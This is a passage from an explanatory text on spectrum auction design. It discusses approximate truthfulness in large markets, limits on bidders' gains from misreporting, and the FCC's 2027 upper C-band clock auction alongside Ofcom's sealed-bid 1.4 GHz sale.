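for every true valuation $v_i$ and every false report $\hat v_i$. In words, once the market is large enough, no lie earns a bidder more than $\varepsilon$ on average.

Suppose there is one licence for every two bidders, each bidder wants one licence, and bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100. With many bidders, the lowest winning bid is about 50. If winners pay their own bids, a bidder who values a licence at 80 gains nothing by bidding 80 and about 29 by bidding 51. Adding bidders only makes the lowest winning bid easier to predict, so truthful bidding does not become optimal as the auction grows. If all winners instead pay the same price of about 50, the bidder gains about 30 by bidding truthfully. Even a bidder who wants several licences has almost no influence on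 that price.

The standard falls between strategyproofness and Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Truthful bidding only has to be nearly optimal on average, but this must hold for every distribution of rivals' reports. A bidder in a large enough market therefore doesn't need precise beliefs about its rivals.

The definition guarantees little in a sale with three main bidders, because it places no limit on how large $n_0$ may be. In Ausubel and colleagues' example of a uniform-price auction, bids fall twice as fast as true values with three bidders, but only 1% faster with a hundred. Selling more licences doesn't make a market large in this sense if the same three companies compete for all of them. Those companies' valuations are also unlikely to be independent draws from one distribution.

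A limit on the gain from lying can apply to auctions of any size. For example, Day and Milgrom's limit for core-selecting rules says that a bidder can gain at most its VCG profit minus its profit from honest bidding. A regulator could calculate this limit for every winner after the sale, but the result would be reliable only if the bids were honest. The limit may also be too high to be reassuring. In the example with A, B and G, it allows A to nearly double its profit under the VCG-nearest rule. The corresponding limit in MLCA is weakest for small bidders.

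Even a limit of zero on what a bidder can gain by lying would not guarantee honest bids, because a bidder could still lie to harm others without lowering its own profit. In Levin and Skrzypacz's model of the CCA, no final bid can raise a bidder's own profit, yet revenue fell by more than half when both bidders were partly quiet and expected each other to be.

### Formats for 2027

After their large CCAs of 2013 and 2014, Austria, Britain and Canada held sales without package bids. Austria used a simple clock auction in 2019, and Canada a clock auction in 2023. RTR (2022), a paper on options for later Austrian sales, recommended the simple clock auction again for one group of licences, unless licences in different regions strongly complemented each other or there was serious concern about bidders driving up prices.

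The largest sale now scheduled is Auction 115, in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) will sell 160 MHz of "upper C-band" spectrum for 5G networks. The FCC adopted the final procedures in November 2026. Langan (2026), in *FCC Sends 2027 Upper C-Band Auction Plan Into Motion*, reports that applications open on 6 January 2027 and bidding starts on 27 April. Companies first bid for interchangeable blocks in an ascending clock phase. An assignment phase then determines which frequencies each winner gets.

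The FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-Band* (2026) set out the detailed proposals in July 2026. The sale covers 3,248 licences, eight in each of 406 areas. In every round, bidders state how many blocks they want in each area at the current price. An area's price rises while demand exceeds supply, usually by 10% per round at first, and all winners there pay the same price per block. The auction has no final bid round in which a company could use a losing bid to raise a rival's payment.

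Large bidders have a reason to ask for less than they want. The FCC identifies three nationwide operators, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. If each wanted three blocks in an area and nobody else took part, demand would exceed supply by one block, and any of them could stop the price from rising by asking for one fewer.

A high opening price would weaken this incentive, and Ofcom said it would consider demand reduction when setting reserve prices for its SMRA. The FCC uses opening prices mainly to avoid many rounds at very low prices, and believes from experience that they affect final prices less. It proposed an opening price of 3 cents per megahertz per person in the 50 largest markets, or $6 million for a block covering 10 million people.

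A company that needs neighbouring areas together cannot make its bids depend on winning both. Even switching truthfully from one area to another is risky, because the system rejects any reduction that would leave demand below supply. Suppose a bidder wants to drop two blocks worth 10 activity points each in one area and take a block worth 20 points in another. If the system lets it drop only one, it frees just 10 points and doesn't get the new block. Unless it bids elsewhere, it also has fewer points in later rounds.

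In four earlier auctions, the FCC reduced this risk by letting bidders submit more bids than their points covered, in case the system could not apply some of them. In July it was inclined to leave this option out of Auction 115, because it saw little benefit for most bidders and thought the option would add complexity and could be misused.

Britain plans a much simpler sale, in which Ofcom will offer 25 MHz as a single block in one round of sealed bids, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom confirms more details for 1.4 GHz spectrum auction*. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of February 2027. With one block and one round, bidders have no packages to value, cannot lower the price by bidding for fewer blocks, and cannot learn from earlier rounds. For a bidder who cares only about its own profit, bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy if the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the winner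 pays its own bid, each bidder has to guess how much its rivals will offer.
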